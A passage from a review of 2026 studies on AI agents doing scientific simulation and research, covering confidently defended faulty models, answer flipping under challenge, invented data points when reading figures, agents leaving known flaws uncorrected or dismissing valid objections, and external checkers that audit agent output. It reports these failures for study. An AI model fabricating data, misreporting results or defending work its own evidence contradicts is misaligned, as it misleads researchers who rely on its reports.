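In both of its set-ups, GPT used the same argument to explain a reaction that was barely happening because of faulty formulas, even though the argument was also used for a reaction that was far too fast.

### Why asking for a justification failed

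Claude's explanation was plausible because it is true of the correct model, in which the methane fraction varies by less than 0.01% (between 0.0024748 and 0.0024750). An unchanged methane level is therefore about as likely if the model is right as if the reaction is missing, so it is hardly evidence for either. The explanation also didn't address the researcher's later challenge, which was about how long the foil takes to fill, because the Damköhler number compares the reaction with the gas supply.

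The challenges gave Claude no new facts and did not make it compare its formula with a published one. Chiang and He say that Claude had repeatedly discussed self-limiting growth while leaving the factor out. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a comprehension–generation gap, where a model can explain the physics correctly but omits a term from the code. They point out that self-criticism is exposed to the same gap because the same model produces it.

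The conversation itself may also make an agent overconfident. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a language model answered 200 questions about images several times each, with its earlier answers in view. After one round it was almost completely certain of its answers, but no more accurate. The model was much smaller than Claude, so the experiment only suggests a mechanism. Chiang and He did not ask their question in a fresh session, which would have helped to show whether the conversation contributed to the error.

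An agent that backs down when challenged is also hard to interpret. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer without hinting whether it was right.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost / wrong ones corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost / wrong ones corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
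| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

When told it was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers and corrected only 11 of its 69 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 did worse when the user only expressed doubt. Gemini 3 Pro was much steadier, but it still left 24 of its 31 errors uncorrected when asked whether it was sure. The models had no tools, and an agent that can rerun a calculation might do better. But a user who only expresses doubt learns little about whether an answer is right from seeing the model defend or change it.

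### Checks from outside the conversation

Chiang and He found the defects by manual audit. They compared the surface-reaction code term by term with published rate formulas and checked the units and the links between parts of the model. Several simpler checks would have shown that something was wrong.

The easiest check is the limiting case where coverage is 1 and deposition must be zero. It exposes the missing factor but not the density error, because a wrong density multiplied by zero still gives zero.

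The time needed to fill the foil shows the density error. A full layer contains 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre, and in the GPT models carbon deposits on bare copper at 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ moles per square metre per second. At that rate, a full layer would take about 880 seconds. Chiang and He put the time at around 100 seconds, while the rates they report for Claude's corrected model imply about 1,700. These estimates differ widely, partly because nobody has calibrated the rates against measured growth, but half a second is far too short by any of them.

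A carbon balance is a valid check only if it includes the carbon deposited on the foil. At the paper's flow rates, covering the top of the foil in half a second would use about 13% of the methane entering the tube in that time, so the methane could not have stayed almost unchanged in the way Claude's explanation required. Yet Chiang and He report a nearly perfect mass balance for this version, which suggests that the balance left out the carbon on the foil. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, likewise found simulations that passed automated physics checks but solved a different problem from the one requested.

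The criteria fixed in advance did not catch the error. For the last stage, they required coverage between 0 and 1, a methane balance within 0.3%, and the same result as the previous stage when the reaction was switched off. The faulty version met at least the first two. Chiang and He added the filling time to their recommended checks only afterwards. Fixing criteria early keeps people from adjusting them to fit a result, but it doesn't ensure that they chose the right criteria.

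A measured growth curve would test the rates as well as the formulas. Chiang and He took the furnace's dimensions and operating conditions from their own experiments, but they did not compare the simulated growth rate with a measured one. The corrected model has therefore been verified but not validated, although they call its results "physically validated".

### An experiment that was partly invented

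A measured curve is useful only if the agent reads it correctly. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used agents to add two validation cases to TMAP8. TMAP8, developed at Idaho National Laboratory, predicts how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through reactor materials.

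One case concerned tungsten containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The original researchers grew thin oxide films on some of the samples, heated them to about 1,000 kelvin over four hours, and recorded how much deuterium came out. They published the results as curves in a figure. Bhave and colleagues asked an agent, Codex with ChatGPT 5.4, to turn the curves into numbers. It captured some complicated trends, but it ignored some data points and made others up, without expressing any doubt. The team eventually digitised the figure by hand and used those values in the published comparison.

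Had the invented points stayed, the comparison would have contained an extra term:

computed value − digitised value = (computed value − measured value) + (measured value − digitised value)

The last bracket has nothing to do with tungsten, so it could make a good model fail or a bad one pass. Bhave and colleagues also tuned several parameters, including those for the release of heavy water, until the model followed the experimental curves. With invented points in the file, they could have fitted the model to measurements that were never made.

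Reading figures remains a weakness of newer models. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for 1,119 single values from figures in biology preprints. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. All 16 gave a number every time, although the prompt's fixed answer format may have discouraged them from expressing doubt. Eight models answered 4 for a bar that ended at 4.99, beyond the last label on the axis.

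A curve needs many such readings. If each had an independent 87.5% chance of being within 5%, 20 readings would all be that accurate only about 7% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because errors on one curve are probably not independent. Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent was right 97.4% of the time with the source tables and 90.0% with only the figures, so it is worth asking the experimenters for their data. If they can't supply it, plotting the digitised points over the original figure would at least reveal the large mistakes.

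### What the safeguards missed

Bhave and colleagues worked under strict rules modelled on quality standards for nuclear software. A file in the code repository told the agent how to test and document its work. The team kept logs of the sessions and labelled contributions made with AI. They recommend automatic checks that block submissions that lack required records, and insist that a human other than the developer review every change.

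They say the instructions made such inventions less frequent, but this is only an impression, because they did not run the same tasks without the instructions. In long sessions the agent overlooked rules in the file. Agents' summaries of the logs for human readers sometimes obscured how decisions had been made.

None of the automatic safeguards compares the digitised data with the figure. A test that checks a simulation against a stored file will pass if both contain the same mistake. Bhave and colleagues argue that validation cases suit agents well because the right answer is known and errors are "identifiable by design", but this is true only if somebody other than the agent supplies it.

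In their other case, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to reproduce a published model of tritium release from a lithium ceramic. It left out a term for tritium that escapes when radiation damage heals, repeating an ambiguity in the original paper. The simulation then trapped too much tritium, and the team found the omission through human review and testing. They later reduced the model's error from 23.1% to 9.2% by fitting eight parameters to the measured curve, so the lower figure shows only how well the model can be fitted to that curve.

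### How far the two cases generalise

Both studies are small. Chiang and He followed one researcher through 71 prompts on one problem, and that researcher also classified the failures. The GPT model changed partway through one set-up. Bhave and colleagues report two cases and one failed digitisation. Such studies can show that a failure can happen, even with experienced developers and strict rules, but not how often. They also can't support Chiang and He's conclusion that GPT tends towards silent drift and Claude towards confident misvalidation.

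There is better evidence for the underlying problem of simulations that run but solve the wrong equations. Song and colleagues tested language models on 220 MOOSE tasks with known equations. When the models had only the program's error messages to guide repairs, 39% to 40% of all tasks ended with a simulation that ran but didn't match the intended physics closely enough. When the models received a report of the mismatched terms, the share was still 28% to 31%. Song and colleagues did not ask the models to defend their results, so how often models confidently validate faulty simulations remains unknown. To measure this, researchers could give agents a mixture of correct and faulty simulations, challenge the agents on each one in the same words, and count how often they defend each kind.

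## Agents that overlook contradictions in their own results

The agent that simulated graphene growth defended its faulty model against a user who kept doubting it. Most agents have no such user, so they must notice for themselves when a result contradicts their data or well-known physics. Four studies from 2026 tested whether agents notice such contradictions.

### Cosmology with and without a manual

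In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for astrophysics, on eighteen tasks. Fourteen required CAMB, a program that calculates what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like in a universe with given properties. CMBAgent worked on these in its One-Shot mode, which has no separate planning or review. The reference values were also calculated, using the benchmark's own code. The score was the accuracy of the input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of the output curve, and a run without a usable output file scored zero.

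With access to CAMB's documentation, CMBAgent scored 0.85 on average, and without it 0.15. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model used without any agent system, scored about zero because its code failed in 91% of the runs. (The abstract gives "about zero" as the score without context, but this applies only to the bare model.)

About 62% of the CMBAgent runs without documentation produced a usable file. In 47% of all these runs, the parameters were roughly right but the curve was wrong, so about three quarters of the usable files contained a silent error. Documentation prevented most of these errors. In one task, however, even the fully equipped agent usually left out a setting, which made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000. Comparing it with any published curve of the same quantity would have exposed the mistake.

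### A galaxy with an implausible halo

The other four tasks used the Deep Research mode, in which specialised agents split the work into steps, criticise it and retry what failed. In each task, the agents had to fit a model to measured data and report a posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible parameter value, given the data and any prior assumptions. Rawat and Flek compared the results with published values and gave no credit for any result that differed by three standard deviations or more.

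One stress test used the spiral galaxy NGC 3198. Its gas orbits too fast for the visible matter to hold it, so astronomers infer a surrounding halo of dark matter. The agent received the measured orbital speeds and the visible matter's contribution to those speeds. It had to find the halo's mass and its concentration, which describes how strongly the dark matter gathers towards the centre.

In one run the agent reported a concentration of 1.19, where the published value is 6.8 ± 2.0, and a mass about 8.5 times the published one. Rawat and Flek call such a low concentration physically impossible. In the agent's own plot, the total curve followed the measured speeds well enough, but dark matter dominated at every radius. That is inconsistent with the visible matter in the data, yet the agent gave no warning.

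Mass and concentration are hard to separate, because a heavier, more diffuse halo can produce similar speeds to a lighter, more concentrated one. That ambiguity should give a wide error bar, but the agent's was only about 15% of the mass. Across five runs, its mass estimates spanned a factor of about 800, and none came within five standard deviations of the published value. In one run the agent noted that its contour plot was elongated, a sign of this ambiguity, but it did not question its estimates in any run.

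The supernova task seemed to go much better. The agent put dark energy's share of the universe at 0.722, compared with a published 0.720 ± 0.020 from the same data. It also reported the universe's expansion rate as 69.99 ± 0.34 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Supernovae alone cannot determine this rate, because a faster expansion with intrinsically fainter supernovae would look the same. Rawat and Flek say that the result merely reflects the agent's initial assumption that all rates from 50 to 90 were equally likely. That can't be the full explanation, since this assumption alone would give an uncertainty of 40/√12, or about 11.5. More likely, the distances in the data file already assumed a rate of 70, and the fit returned it. An agent that checked 69.99 against the literature would have found excellent agreement and learned nothing. (Rawat and Flek also fault the agent for fitting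 the rate at all, but their prompt asked for it.)

One reported failure may have been a success. In a task on exoplanets, the agent looked for the mass at which the relation between a planet's mass and radius changes. The published value is 127 ± 17 Earth masses. One run gave the logarithm of this mass as 4.94, and Rawat and Flek call the scale inconsistent and say it rules out a comparison. If this is a natural logarithm, the mass is about 140 Earth masses, which agrees with the published value.

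All four tasks got the lowest mark for reporting problems, although only the supernova prompt included a request to comment on the results. Each task had at most five runs. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, for the One-Shot comparison and CMBAgent's default model assignments elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

### Right about the particles, wrong about the reason

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to use a simulation of a light detector in glacial ice to find out whether photon arrival times can be used to tell muons from electrons. All the data were simulated, so nothing was compared with a measurement, but Eulig could check the agent's explanations as well as its results.

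A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so one short stretch of its track sends the detector a sharp burst of light. An electron sets off a shower of secondary particles, whose light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds. The fraction of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is therefore a good way to tell the two apart. At 10 metres, this fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

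None of the five agents with an open-ended prompt found this measure. Three calculated a similar one, the fraction of photons that arrive in the first fifth or quarter of the event's total duration. At 10 metres it averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it distinguishes the particles. The agents took this to mean that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper burst at the start, but the reverse is true.

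Two invented events show how this can happen:

| Event | Photons | Last photon arrives at | In the first quarter of the duration | In the first nanosecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 100 | 80 ns | 92 (92%) | 17 (17%) |
| Muon | 14 | 24 ns | 10 (71%) | 5 (36%) |

The agents' measure depends mostly on the number of photons. The electron event has so many that a few almost certainly arrive late and stretch its duration. Its first quarter then lasts 20 nanoseconds and includes nearly all the photons, while the muon's lasts only 6 nanoseconds. In the simulation, the median at 10 metres was 114 photons for electrons and 14 for muons. At 25 metres, both particles produced about four photons, and the measure was 0.51 for each.

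Eulig concludes that three of the five open-ended agents defended claims that their own data contradicted. This is fair, but the contradiction appears only if someone calculates the one-nanosecond fraction from the same data, which none of the three agents did. Also, one of the three statements Eulig quotes, that electrons "have a higher early fraction than muons", is true of the fraction the agent calculated and false only as a claim about the initial burst.

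### Three separate grades

All three agents noticed that their measure got worse with distance, and they limited their claims accordingly. They were honest about where it worked but wrong about why. Eulig therefore proposes grading AI scientists on three axes:

1. Task outcome: is the result correct?
2. Mechanism fidelity: is the explanation correct, and does it hold under all the conditions the agent claims?
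3. Epistemic honesty: does the agent state its uncertainty and limits, and change its mind when the evidence contradicts it?

Eulig would trust an agent as a co-author only if it passed on all three axes, and would otherwise treat it as a tool. The argument for the extra axes is that a wrong explanation fails in new conditions, where scientists want to use it. If a model will only be used on data like its test data, Eulig accepts that checking the outcome can be enough.

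In another version of the task, the prompt falsely stated that electrons have the higher early fraction. All five agents rejected this after seeing their data, but one then recommended a different measure, the spread of the arrival times. It claimed that the muon's geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table showed 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons. Eulig takes this as evidence that an agent can show honesty without mechanism fidelity. The two axes overlap, though, because an agent that defends an explanation its own table contradicts has also failed to change its mind.

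A prompt with five required steps, including one to challenge the conclusions, seemed to help. None of the five Opus agents given this prompt defended a false explanation. But four of them avoided the error by claiming less. They had abandoned arrival times, mostly in favour of counting photons, and offered no explanation for their chosen measure. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were run once each, and both defended a false explanation.

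Eulig found this failure in 4 of 20 runs with Opus and 3 of 8 with the Gemini models. Testing the agent's explanation at another distance was enough to expose the error in four of these seven runs. Exposing it in the other three required someone who already knew a better measure. Eulig was the only person to classify the runs, and devised these checks afterward, so the counts show that the failure occurs but do not reliably indicate how often.

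### Curing an organism without finding the fault

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), agents must repair simulated organisms. Each organism is a network of 20 genes that responds to three external signals and produces three observable traits. The researchers introduce one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block, weaken or boost genes and switch on signals. It must then give a final diagnosis of the fault before it can test a cure. All the names are invented, so the agent cannot look anything up or recall it from training.

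Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. An agent can cure an organism without finding the fault because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for it. Likewise, XDFT's successful corrections to band gaps did not prove that its diagnoses were correct.

Gogleva and colleagues knew the whole network, so they could simulate every experiment under every possible fault. They call an experiment discriminating if its result would differ noticeably between the true fault and another fault that produces the same initial traits. Such an experiment existed for 43 organisms. The agents ran 6,596 experiments on these organisms before committing to a diagnosis, and 24.1% were discriminating, compared with 19.2% for experiments picked at random.

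Even so, 91% of the sessions included at least one discriminating experiment before the diagnosis. This is weak evidence of skill, because at a rate of 19.2%, ten independent random experiments would include one about 88% of the time. More importantly, only 30% of the diagnoses in these sessions were correct, even though agents typically ran another 16 experiments after their first discriminating one and so had plenty of time to use the result.

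In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the one expected from the true fault than to the one expected from a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and still named G008, and its cure worked.

None of the three results was decisive alone, because the predictions differed by less than the researchers' threshold, but together they could have been stronger evidence. If each result had been twice as likely under the true fault as under a fault in G008 (an invented figure), the three together would have favoured the true fault by eight to one. The decisive result came only after the diagnosis was final, when a trait measured 0.60, not the 0.79 expected from a fault in G008.

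### Why the evidence did not help

The researchers then gave all seven models in the study the same questions about completed investigations, with less and less help:

| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults, their predictions and one decisive result | 97–100% |
| Two possible faults, their predictions and the full experiment log | 88–100% |
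| Two possible faults and the full log | 51–74% |
| The full log only | 37–77% |
| Nothing (the model's own investigation) | 9–58% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long log and draw the right conclusion from it if they knew what results to expect from each fault. When they had to work out those expectations themselves, some did hardly better than chance. This fits the behaviour of the agents that recomputed published papers, which mostly criticised a paper only after they had calculated a number to compare.

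Alibaba's model Qwen 3.5 named the correct fault from the log alone in 77% of cases, but when given two faults to choose from, it picked the correct one in only 53%. Choosing between two faults should be easier than naming one unaided, so the paired question may not be a clean test of the ability to make predictions.

The models also often treated uninformative results as evidence. When two faults predicted practically the same value, the models called the result uninformative in only 30% to 53% of cases. Otherwise, they usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer.

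The study sets a demanding standard. Gogleva and colleagues consider the fault identifiable in 53 of the 60 organisms, but they judged this with full knowledge of the network, which the agents had to infer from a few dozen experiments. No human scientists took the test, so we do not know how well an expert would have done.

### An objection raised and dismissed

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software once on each of 100 research tasks drawn from published papers. The agents received the scientific background and an open question but not the published answer. Another AI agent then searched the logs, code and reports of all 800 runs for 45 types of failure.

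In one run, an agent based on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro tested whether programs can recognise slipping in signals that the agent had generated itself. No program was right more than 85% of the time, so the agent declared the hypothesis refuted. Yet in its discussion, the agent called it "plausible" that its artificial data were harder than real data and thus understated the achievable accuracy.

This was the right objection, but the agent dismissed it with three arguments, one of which relied on a pattern it had built into the data. It also had direct evidence for the objection, since accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version with stronger slip signals, before the agent weakened the signals and added noise. The agent's conclusion did not match the published one.

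Fei and colleagues say the agent engineered the negative result. That claim may be too strong, since the agent could also have been trying to make the test more realistic after seeing a perfect score. Either way, the verdict depended on a signal strength the agent chose, and the agent knew that a different choice gave the opposite verdict.

Fei and colleagues report that agents found a severe flaw in their own work and delivered the work without correcting it in 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5%. An AI judge produced this count, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in this category of failure than in the others. In a sample of 50 runs, about 15% of the judge's findings across all categories did not match those of human experts. The judge also found an average of nearly 16 failures per run. Every agent had to review its own report at the end, so agents had an opportunity to list a flaw in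 almost every run. Many human papers also end with serious limitations that have not been fixed, so the 82.5% is hard to interpret without a comparison with human papers.

### Not produced, not noticed or not weighted

An agent can reach a conclusion that conflicts with its results because it never produced the evidence that would reveal the conflict, because it had the evidence but did not notice what it meant, or because it noticed and gave it too little weight. The four studies support these explanations to different degrees:

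| Study | Not produced | Not noticed | Not weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and Flek | Supernova task | Galaxy task | Cannot tell |
| Eulig | Three runs | Three runs | One run |
| Gogleva and colleagues | Mainly the weaker models | Main finding | One example, weakly |
| Fei and colleagues | Not isolated | Reports that conflict with the run's own files | Slip task |

Missing evidence seems to explain some of the poor diagnoses in Gogleva and colleagues' data, although they argue that it does not. In 108 of the 420 sessions, the agent never experimented on the faulty gene or signal, and none of those diagnoses was correct. Qwen 3.5 was right in 26% of its own investigations, but 77% of the time when it read logs that came almost entirely from Opus 4.6. Opus was right 58% of the time in both settings. Reading a finished log is probably easier than running an investigation, so better experiments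 don't explain all of Qwen's improvement. But its 77% accuracy shows that the logs often contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, even when Opus had missed it.

An agent is likely to notice a contradiction only if it knows what its explanation predicts. In one of Eulig's runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that electrons always produce the wider spread of arrival times, but its own table showed the opposite at two of three distances. The prediction was clear, but the agent apparently never compared it with the table. Such omissions also seem common in the 100-task study, where the judge found that 77.5% of the runs had conclusions that did not follow from the method. For the galaxy NGC 3198, Rawat and Flek describe only what the agent reported, so it may have noticed the strange halo without reporting it.

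The evidence that agents give contradictions too little weight comes from individual cases, and one of them is ambiguous. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that its preferred measure had reversed at 25 metres, but attributed this to scattered light and still called the measure robust. Eulig counts this as a failure, but the reversal disappears when data from many runs are combined. The agent was right to give one noisy result little weight, although it had no evidence for its explanation.

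A forecasting task in the 100-task study is a clearer example. An agent reported that its simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%, although the network had barely learned anything. The agent called this finding "uninterpretable" in its own review but left the 22.4% figure in the first lines of the abstract. Retraining the network or adding a simpler comparison would have taken very little work.

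Fei and colleagues attribute such failures to the language models rather than to the software around them, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and software. Their design can't separate the two, because no model ran in more than one program. Six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a different program. Their own explanation of the problem also implicates the software, which didn't force agents to change their reports after an unfavourable review.

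### Did newer models do better?

Only Gogleva and colleagues tested several generations of models from one developer on the same task. Of the 60 organisms, OpenAI's GPT-4o diagnosed 7% correctly, GPT-4.1 28% and the newer GPT-5.1 only 15%. A newer model was therefore not always better, though each model tried each organism only once. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best with 53%, while Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 40% correctly, Qwen 3.5 30% and DeepSeek V3 22%.

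The 100-task study tested the most recent models: besides DeepSeek V4 Pro, it included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judge found invented results in only 3 of 100 runs each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. The totals for all types of failure were much closer, ranging from 1,396 for Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max. Leaving a known flaw uncorrected was among the ten most frequent failures for seven of the eight models. The strongest models invented far fewer results, but they still often failed to correct flaws they had found themselves. The study used Claude Opus 5 only as a judge, so it did not test whether that model would do better.

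## Separate programs and models that check an agent's work

Agents judge their own work poorly, so some developers have a separate checker judge it instead. The checker may be another language model or a fixed program. How much this helps depends largely on whether the checker has information that the agent lacked.

### Why a second look by the same model adds little

A model that reviews its own answer has the same information it had when writing it. It may catch a slip, such as a lost minus sign, but if it learned a wrong formula, it will accept that formula again when it reviews the answer.

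In 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that when models reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback, their answers did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, but later ones have not clearly overcome the problem. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, three of the four models gave only a few more right answers after being asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-5.2 gave far fewer.

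Outside information helps more. In Song and colleagues' tests, fewer simulations still had the wrong physics when models received a list of mismatched terms than when they saw only error messages. A published value, another program's output or a conservation law can also serve as outside information, as long as its truth doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, warns that a verifier can make the same systematic errors as the system it checks. Calculating the same quantity by two methods has a similar limit, because the results will agree if both contain the same conceptual mistake.

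### How the Judge Agent checks a simulation

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system whose checker mostly applies classical mathematics. A Plan Agent turns the user's request into a specification with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantities wanted and the tolerance. A Judge Agent then reviews the specification. If it rejects the specification, the system can redesign it up to three times. If it approves, an Execute Agent writes and runs the program, and the Judge Agent audits the result. Yang describes the Judge Agent's verification logic as deterministic, so it is closer to ordinary program code than to the judges in DREAMS.

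The Judge looks for three mathematical properties.

A problem is **well-posed** if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the input causes only a small change in that solution. The Judge checks whether the boundary conditions and starting state are complete and compatible. For example, it rejected a request to solve the heat equation without an initial temperature.

**Convergence** means that the computed solution approaches the exact one as the grid becomes finer. For many methods, mathematicians have worked out the conditions for this, and the Judge can check them before anything runs. In a simple flow simulation, the fluid must not cross more than one grid cell per time step. If it moves at 10 metres per second through cells of 1 millimetre, the time step can be at most 0.1 milliseconds. In a model of burning methane, where the fastest process was about ten billion times faster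 than the slowest, the Judge rejected a simple time-stepping method that becomes unstable in such cases.

An **error bound** is a guaranteed upper limit on the numerical error. Yang's system adds up the errors from all the steps of a calculation:

total error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + …

Here ε₁ is the error made in step 1, and L₁ is the largest factor by which later steps can amplify it. In an invented example, two steps each make an error of 0.001, and the second amplifies the first one's error tenfold. The bound is then 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011. If the tolerance is 0.005, the Execute Agent has to refine the grid. With a second-order method, halving the cell size reduces the bound to about 0.003, which is within the tolerance.

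The Judge also checks that the units match, that the plan classifies the problem correctly, and that the computer can run the job. After the run, it audits the results for violations of conservation laws, broken symmetries and impossible values such as negative concentrations.

### From 42% silent failures to 1.5%

Yang tested the system on 134 cases, which came from three sources:

- Twelve were development problems with known or very accurate solutions. Yang had also used them to design the checks, so the system's perfect score on them means little.
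- Seventy-two came from 12 outside scientists, who each submitted six problems from their own research. They had already solved these problems and judged the system's answers against their own. A coordinator from outside Yang's company collected all the problems before the first run.
- Fifty were difficult inputs that Yang wrote to probe the system's weak points.

| Checks in use | Silent failures (of 134) | Share |
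|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 42% |
| Before the run only | 8 | 6% |
| Before and after the run | 2 | 1.5% |

The best evidence comes from the 72 outside problems, of which the system solved 38 (53%) without the Judge and 64 (89%) with it. The well-posedness check contributed most: without it, the system solved only 50. The audit flagged 6 of the 64 successes, and a consultation settled 5 of these. Part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts that the Judge's rejections trigger, since no comparison gave the system the same number of attempts without the Judge.

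The 1.5% figure is less reliable. Yang's supplement lists ten difficult inputs that passed the checks before the run but gave qualitatively wrong answers, while the table above implies at most eight such failures among all 134 cases. The audit missed three of the ten, rather than the two implied by the 1.5% figure, which would make the final rate at least 2.2%.

The starting figure is also odd, because it implies a lower failure rate on the difficult inputs than on the scientists' ordinary problems. Yang reports wrong answers without the Judge on 5 development problems and 34 outside ones, which leaves 17 wrong answers on the 50 difficult inputs, or 34%.

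There are other reasons for caution. Yang, the study's only author, founded the company that develops the system and discloses this as a significant conflict of interest. The main text says the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the supplement names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The large reduction in silent failures is plausible, since unchecked agents make many elementary numerical mistakes, but an independent group should repeat the test.

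Both failures that Yang counts occurred near a point where a system can settle into more than one state. One involved a column under a heavy load. A perfectly straight column satisfies the equations, but above a critical load the slightest disturbance makes it buckle. The program returned a symmetrical solution, and the audit found nothing wrong with it. Yang suggests changing the inputs by 5% and flagging the result if the solution changes by more than half, but has not yet tested this.

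### Testing finished simulations against physical laws

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a team of agents for phase-field simulations, which represent a material's internal structure as smoothly varying fields. Its main example is copper, which is made of many small crystals called grains. In hot copper, large grains grow at the expense of small ones, so the number of grains falls. One agent, the Skeptic, tries to show that each finished simulation is physically wrong.

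For grain growth, it checks that the simulation reached its end time, started with the requested number of grains and never gained any. It also tests a known law for how the number of grains N falls with time t:

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = kt

N₀ is the initial number and k is a constant that depends on temperature. At 750 kelvin, one simulation started with 15 grains and gave k = 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per nanosecond. After 4,000 nanoseconds, the law predicts 1/(1/15 + 0.235), or about 3.3 grains, and the simulation ended with 3. The Skeptic accepts a run only if k is positive and a straight-line fit of 1/N against time has an R² of at least 0.90 (a perfect fit has an R² of 1).

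In a benchmark of 25 tasks, 19 simulations finished with fewer grains than they started with, and the Skeptic accepted 15 of them. By Manna and colleagues' own account, the four it rejected had coarsened correctly and fallen just short of the R² threshold. With so few grains, the count falls in large, irregular steps, so a straight line fits poorly even when the physics is right. The other six simulations never finished, so a simple completion check would have caught them. Manna and colleagues present these results as evidence that the Skeptic removes results that look fine but are wrong, but the benchmark contains no clear example of it catching a finished but physically wrong simulation.

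The threshold would also reject some good simulations written by experts. Manna and colleagues compared the agent's simulations with expert-written ones, which had an R² of 0.750 at 450 kelvin, 0.804 at 600 and 0.922 at 750, so only those at 750 kelvin would pass. At 300 kelvin the grains did not grow, which is what the theory predicts, but a test that requires growth would reject this result too.

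On the other hand, the law holds for any positive k, so a single run can pass with the wrong growth rate. In four of the 25 tasks, the agent used placeholder values instead of the properties of copper. These simulations failed because they did not finish, yet three of the four met the R² threshold. (Another passage says that these simulations never advanced in time, which is hard to reconcile with the reported fits.)

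Manna and colleagues point out that the Skeptic accepted the same 15 results as the benchmark's own criteria, but this is hardly independent confirmation because both use the same R² threshold. Their most accurate result is also a test of verification. They used 1,000 simulations to recover the activation energy, which controls how strongly growth depends on temperature. They got 0.228 electronvolts, compared with a reference value of 0.230 that they had put into the simulations themselves.

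The Skeptic's tests are stricter when they check an exact physical law. In a simulation of an iron–chromium alloy separating into two phases, the total amount of chromium must stay constant. It changed by 6.3 parts per million, within the test's limit of 10. A program that creates or destroys chromium would fail this test, but one in which chromium moves ten times too fast could pass.

### Checking a calculation before it runs

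*LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds errors earlier. It is built for DFT calculations with several linked stages, which agents often connect wrongly. For example, to find a material's density of states (the number of electron states at each energy), a program first calculates the electron density and saves it to a file. The next stage should read that file, but if it reads an old one from another material, the program may run normally and return a plausible but wrong answer.

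An agent first writes a contract that lists the stages and the files each one needs and produces. Ordinary code then checks the input files against this contract and the DFT program's rules. In the example above, it checks that the density-of-states stage uses the density from the preceding stage. If a check fails, the responsible agent receives the specific error and tries again. The calculation starts only when every check passes.

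Vegh and colleagues measured the effect by removing parts of the system. Each version attempted 23 tasks three times:

| Version | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 100% |
| No contract | 87% |
| Repairs only after a failed calculation | 71% |
| No checks or repairs before the calculation | 58% |
| Language model with documentation only | 1.4% |

Checking early also reduced token use. The full system used about 49,000 tokens per successful result, compared with 102,000 for the version that made repairs only after a calculation had failed.

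The contribution of the checks without the repairs is harder to measure, because removing the checks also disables the repairs. Vegh and colleagues also built the system up piece by piece. Adding checks that could only reject a project raised the pass rate from 58% to 80%. Rejection alone cannot turn a failed run into a successful one, so something else must have helped, possibly an automatic clean-up of the input files, which raised the share with valid fields from 38% to 84% in the main benchmark.

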